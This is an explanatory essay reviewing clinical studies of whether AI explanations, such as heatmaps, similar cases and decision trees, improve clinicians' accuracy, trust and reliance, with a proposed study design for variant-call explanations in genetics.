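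The scientist, however, has more ways to check than the participants, who had only a photograph. She has databases, the family's reads and a second test. The classification rules also limit the damage from a wrong effect score, which can add at most 4 points. In the experiment, by contrast, a participant could abandon a correct diagnosis because of a single wrong prediction.

Checking a variant call is more like judging a face. The scientist forms her own opinion from a picture of the reads, much of which the variant caller also used. A map that highlighted certain reads might affect her much as the facial maps affected the geneticists, but the experiment can't show that it would.

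### Accuracy with and without explanations

Larger experiments in other fields have compared the same model with and without explanations. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) tested 116 clinicians on images of melanomas and harmless moles. The program looks for features that dermatologists use, such as black dots near the edge of the mole, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. It then names the features and outlines them on the image. The explanation therefore shows part of how the program reaches its diagnosis, although a neural network detects the features.

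Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and one junior doctor to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. Their model compares parts of each image with parts of its training images. To explain an estimate of 30 weeks, for example, it shows the parts that match those of another 30-week fetus.

In a third experiment, by Jin and colleagues (2024), 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on scans, with a heatmap as the explanation. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) consider it one of the more reliable studies in their systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*

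| Task | Measure | No AI | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | Accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Brain tumours | Accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Age of a fetus | Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |

In all three experiments, most of the improvement came from the prediction. Explanations added a little more, but the gains were too small to rule out chance. The clinicians worked through the conditions in the same order, with explanations last, so practice could account for some of these gains.

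Explanations may still affect individual clinicians, because gains and losses can cancel out in an average. With explanations, 52 of the clinicians in the melanoma study became more accurate, 34 became less accurate and 30 stayed the same. In the ultrasound study, the average error fell by 7.1 days for two participants and rose by 4.6 days for another. Four of the ten participants did worse with explanations than without. Some of this variation would have occurred if they had simply repeated the task, so these results don't prove that explanations harmed those four.

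The accuracy figures are partly out of date, because the facial and melanoma models both use ResNet-50, an image network from 2015. A newer model might make far fewer mistakes. The comparison between explained and unexplained predictions should stay useful for longer, because the clinicians saw the same model's predictions in both conditions. But people may react differently to a model that is seldom wrong, and may stop checking it.

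### Trust, confidence and reliance

An explanation can change how a clinician feels about a model without improving her decisions. Nicolson and colleagues therefore distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. A clinician may distrust a model and still follow its advice because she is unsure of her own judgement. Confidence is separate from both and refers to how sure she is of her own answer.

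In the melanoma study, explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the program's decisions by about 18%, while accuracy hardly changed. Trust also depended heavily on agreement, with an average score of 7.55 when clinicians agreed with the program and 4.80 when they did not. Trusting the program more when it agrees is a poor way to discover mistakes that it shares with the clinician.

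In the ultrasound study, explanations slightly raised confidence but did not raise trust. Average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5, which could be due to chance. By the end of the experiment, participants were also less comfortable using such programs at work. One wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought".

To measure reliance, Nicolson and colleagues used the weight of advice:

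weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

Suppose a sonographer first estimates 200 days, then sees the model's estimate of 214 and changes hers to 207. The weight is (200 − 207) / (200 − 214) = 0.5, so she moved halfway to the model's estimate. On average, the weight was 0.65 with predictions alone and 0.71 with explanations, a difference that could again be due to chance.

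If the true age is 210 days, the model's estimate was closer than her first one, and Nicolson and colleagues count her change as appropriate reliance. If it is 195 days, her first estimate was closer, and they count the change as over-reliance. If the model's estimate is closer and she ignores it, they count that as under-reliance.

Under this definition, moving towards a model that was less accurate than she was counts as over-reliance, even if her answer improves. If the true age is 206 days, her first estimate was wrong by 6 days and the model's by 8. Her move to 207 therefore counts as over-reliance, although her error fell to one day. Clinicians are less able to compromise in this way on a variant call, because the patient either has the variant or does not.

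The share of appropriate reliance was 65.8% without explanations and 69.2% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. When participants had explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so most participants would have done better by copying its estimates. They had little practice at judging fetal age by eye, because sonographers normally measure the fetus.

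Clinicians can therefore rely too little on AI as well as too much. A scientist who dismisses a correct call because its explanation looks strange could miss the cause of a child's illness.

Many studies of trust measure only what clinicians report. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies published by March 2023. Explanations increased trust in five studies, had no clear effect in three, and had an effect that depended on the explanation in two. The largest study surveyed 295 doctors in Taiwan. Those who found a program's results easier to understand were more willing to use it, but a survey can't show whether they would notice its mistakes.

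### When the model is wrong

The FDA worries about automation bias, and the melanoma study offers little evidence that explanations reduce it by giving people a reason to disagree. Agreement with the program's wrong diagnoses rose from 63.0% without explanations to 67.9% with them. The true change could be anything from a fall of 1 percentage point to a rise of 11, so the study does not prove that explanations increased this agreement.

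The 63% includes any cases in which clinicians would have made the same mistake unaided, because there were only two possible answers. It therefore doesn't show how often the program misled them. The study of geneticists measured influence better, because it compared each geneticist's answers before and after seeing the prediction.

Other experiments with wrong AI outputs are mostly discouraging too. Ud Din and colleagues cite a 2023 mammography study in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with added numbers reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions. In a smaller 2025 experiment, ten clinicians followed the AI in 86% of cases, although the researchers had deliberately included cases that it misclassified. Among the 35 neurosurgeons, 31% of the changes that explanations prompted were wrong.

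Clinicians may not read an explanation more carefully when they need it most. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, tracked doctors' eyes as they treated six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors examined a mannequin and the patient's data, then chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. Some of the AI's recommendations were unsafe, but according to Ud Din and colleagues, the doctors paid no more attention to the explanations for these than to those for safe recommendations.

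This is understandable, because a doctor doesn't know in advance which advice is unsafe. Interviews with 16 doctors and pharmacists, which Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise, suggest further reasons. Some skipped explanations that seemed long or redundant, or that delayed a decision. Others misunderstood them or used them only to confirm what they already thought. In a later study of chemotherapy prescriptions by the same team, the 41 practitioners were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them recognise the wrong ones.

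### What the reviews count

The systematic review of medical imaging by Ud Din and colleagues appears more favourable. It included 51 studies, 34 of which directly measured the effect on clinical decisions. The reviewers judged the effect positive in 23 of these, mixed in six, absent in four and negative in one.

But those 23 studies do not all show a benefit from explanations, because Ud Din and colleagues accepted comparisons with either an unexplained AI or no AI. If doctors do better with a prediction and an explanation than with nothing, the prediction alone may have helped them. Ud Din and colleagues don't report how many studies compared the same model with and without explanations, so readers can't tell how many of the 23 found a benefit from the explanation itself.

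At least some of the labels in Ud Din and colleagues' review are too generous. The review counts the neurosurgeons' whole rise in accuracy among the positive results, but later points out that adding heatmaps to the predictions made no statistically significant difference. It also describes the geneticists' opinions of the facial maps as favourable, although the average usefulness rating was negative.

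Only six of the 51 studies directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong outputs. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. The six had only 86 participants in total. Five others addressed the question indirectly.

Most of the studies are also small. The median number of clinicians per study was 10. Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias, partly because they automatically gave that rating to any study with fewer than 10 clinicians.

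Studies in working hospitals are rarer still. In 2020, researchers gave 45 emergency doctors an AI reading of chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19, along with a heatmap. The model was accurate, but the doctors did not change their diagnoses. A 2025 study of narrowed neck arteries reported better diagnoses at three centres. Such studies show how a whole system performs in practice, but they can isolate the effect of an explanation only if some doctors use the same system without one.

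### Which explanations exposed which errors

Heatmaps and other attributions are the most common explanations in the imaging review, appearing in 37 of the 51 studies. Clinicians often rate them well, but the better experiments find little effect on accuracy. More detail can even reduce accuracy. In a 2025 study of breast cancer, 28 clinicians did worse as the researchers added maps of the tumour to the AI's output.

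Ud Din and colleagues find explanations more promising when they show similar cases or present evidence for and against a diagnosis. In a 2024 experiment with 16 readers, similar cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another experiment, ten clinicians were more accurate when given arguments on both sides than when given a single prediction. These were the two studies that found a benefit when the AI was wrong. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that comparing alternatives makes clinicians think in a way that looking at a heatmap does not.

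The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Counterfactual explanations show how an image would have to change for the model to give a different answer. The strongest study in their favour had 118 participants who were not medical experts. The review also leaves out the melanoma study, which used named medical features as explanations, and the ultrasound study, which used similar images. Both compared the model with explanations to the same model without them, and neither found a significant gain in accuracy.

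Different explanations may also expose different errors. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues (2026) asked ten experienced radiologists to stage lung cancer, which means recording the tumour's size and how far it has spread. The AI was a mock-up whose recommendations and explanations came from a consultant radiologist's reports. The researchers altered one recommendation for each participant to create a disagreement. Each radiologist saw three cases, one with each type of explanation.

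| Explanation | Errors it could expose | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap on the scan | Mistakes in finding tumours | It did not show how the AI chose the stage |
| Plot of features the AI had learned | A crude general rule, such as judging tumours by their distance from the main one | Radiologists found it abstract and hard to read |
| Decision tree | Mistakes in the steps from tumours to stage | It took more effort to follow |

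The feature plots were the least popular, partly because some radiologists blamed the explanation instead of the AI when a plot revealed that the AI was using a crude rule. A developer who chose explanations by popularity might therefore discard one that exposes errors.

All three types made the radiologists more willing to adopt the system, but only one stage changed after a radiologist saw an explanation. The study didn't measure accuracy. Its test of usefulness was also easy to pass, because the researchers compared the ratings with the lowest score on the scale, so any higher rating counted in favour. The explanations were mock-ups, so the results show what radiologists might do with good explanations but not whether real software can produce them.

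The distinction between types of error still applies in genetics. Highlighted reads might help a scientist see that a variant caller relied on misaligned reads. A table of evidence codes, which resembles a decision tree, can show her that the software counted the same evidence twice. Neither explanation would expose both errors.

### Who benefits

Experiments have given conflicting results about which clinicians need an explanation. In a study of chest X-rays that Rosenbacke and colleagues describe, 117 emergency and internal medicine doctors became more accurate when marks on the image accompanied the advice, while 106 radiologists showed no clear gain. This makes sense if the marks mainly showed the less specialised doctors where to look. The original paper's title specifies that the advice was correct, so the result doesn't show that explanations protect such doctors from wrong advice.

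The melanoma study found the opposite. Clinicians with more experience of the technique gained slightly more from explanations, and the group that rarely used the technique had the largest drop in accuracy. The explanations in this study named specialised features, which a beginner may not be able to judge. However, the correlation with experience was only 0.2, so experience did not predict any one clinician's result well.

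Nicolson and colleagues also found that age, clinical experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would improve. The only useful sign came afterwards, when participants who called the explanations helpful tended to be the ones whose estimates had improved. With ten participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of experience.

These results are a reason not to assume that one explanation would suit both the scientist and the paediatrician in the girl's case.

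### Testing explanations on variants

None of these experiments tested explanations of variant calls or classifications. The imaging review excludes genomic data, and none of the ten studies in the review by Rosenbacke and colleagues concerned DNA variants. Applying their results to a variant caller or an effect predictor therefore means extrapolating from other kinds of work.

A laboratory could directly test how explanations affect judgement, using variants whose status it already knows. One group of scientists would see the model's output alone, another the output with an explanation, and a third the output with evidence they could check, such as the family's reads or results for other variants in the gene. Each scientist would record a judgement before seeing any of this, so the researchers could tell what the model had changed. The study would need separate results for calls and classifications,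 because a good explanation of one gives little information about the other.

Such a study would also need many wrong outputs, which could include false calls from misplaced reads and harmless *MSH2* variants that get points for pathogenicity under the usual REVEL thresholds. If scientists accept 60% of wrong outputs when given no explanations, researchers would need about 390 judgements of wrong outputs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50%. If each scientist judged ten, each group would need at least 39 people, and probably more because one person's answers tend to be similar. In the study of geneticists, the 13 people given explanations made at most 78 such judgements.

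Including fake explanations would make the test more informative. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes an experiment in which researchers shuffled the reasons for a recommended insulin dose in ten cases, so that the listed influences were matched to the wrong features, and did not tell the doctors. In a test on variants, researchers could attribute a score to conservation when the model had relied on something else. If scientists became as confident with the fake reasons as with the real ones, their confidence would come from having an explanation at all, not from its content.
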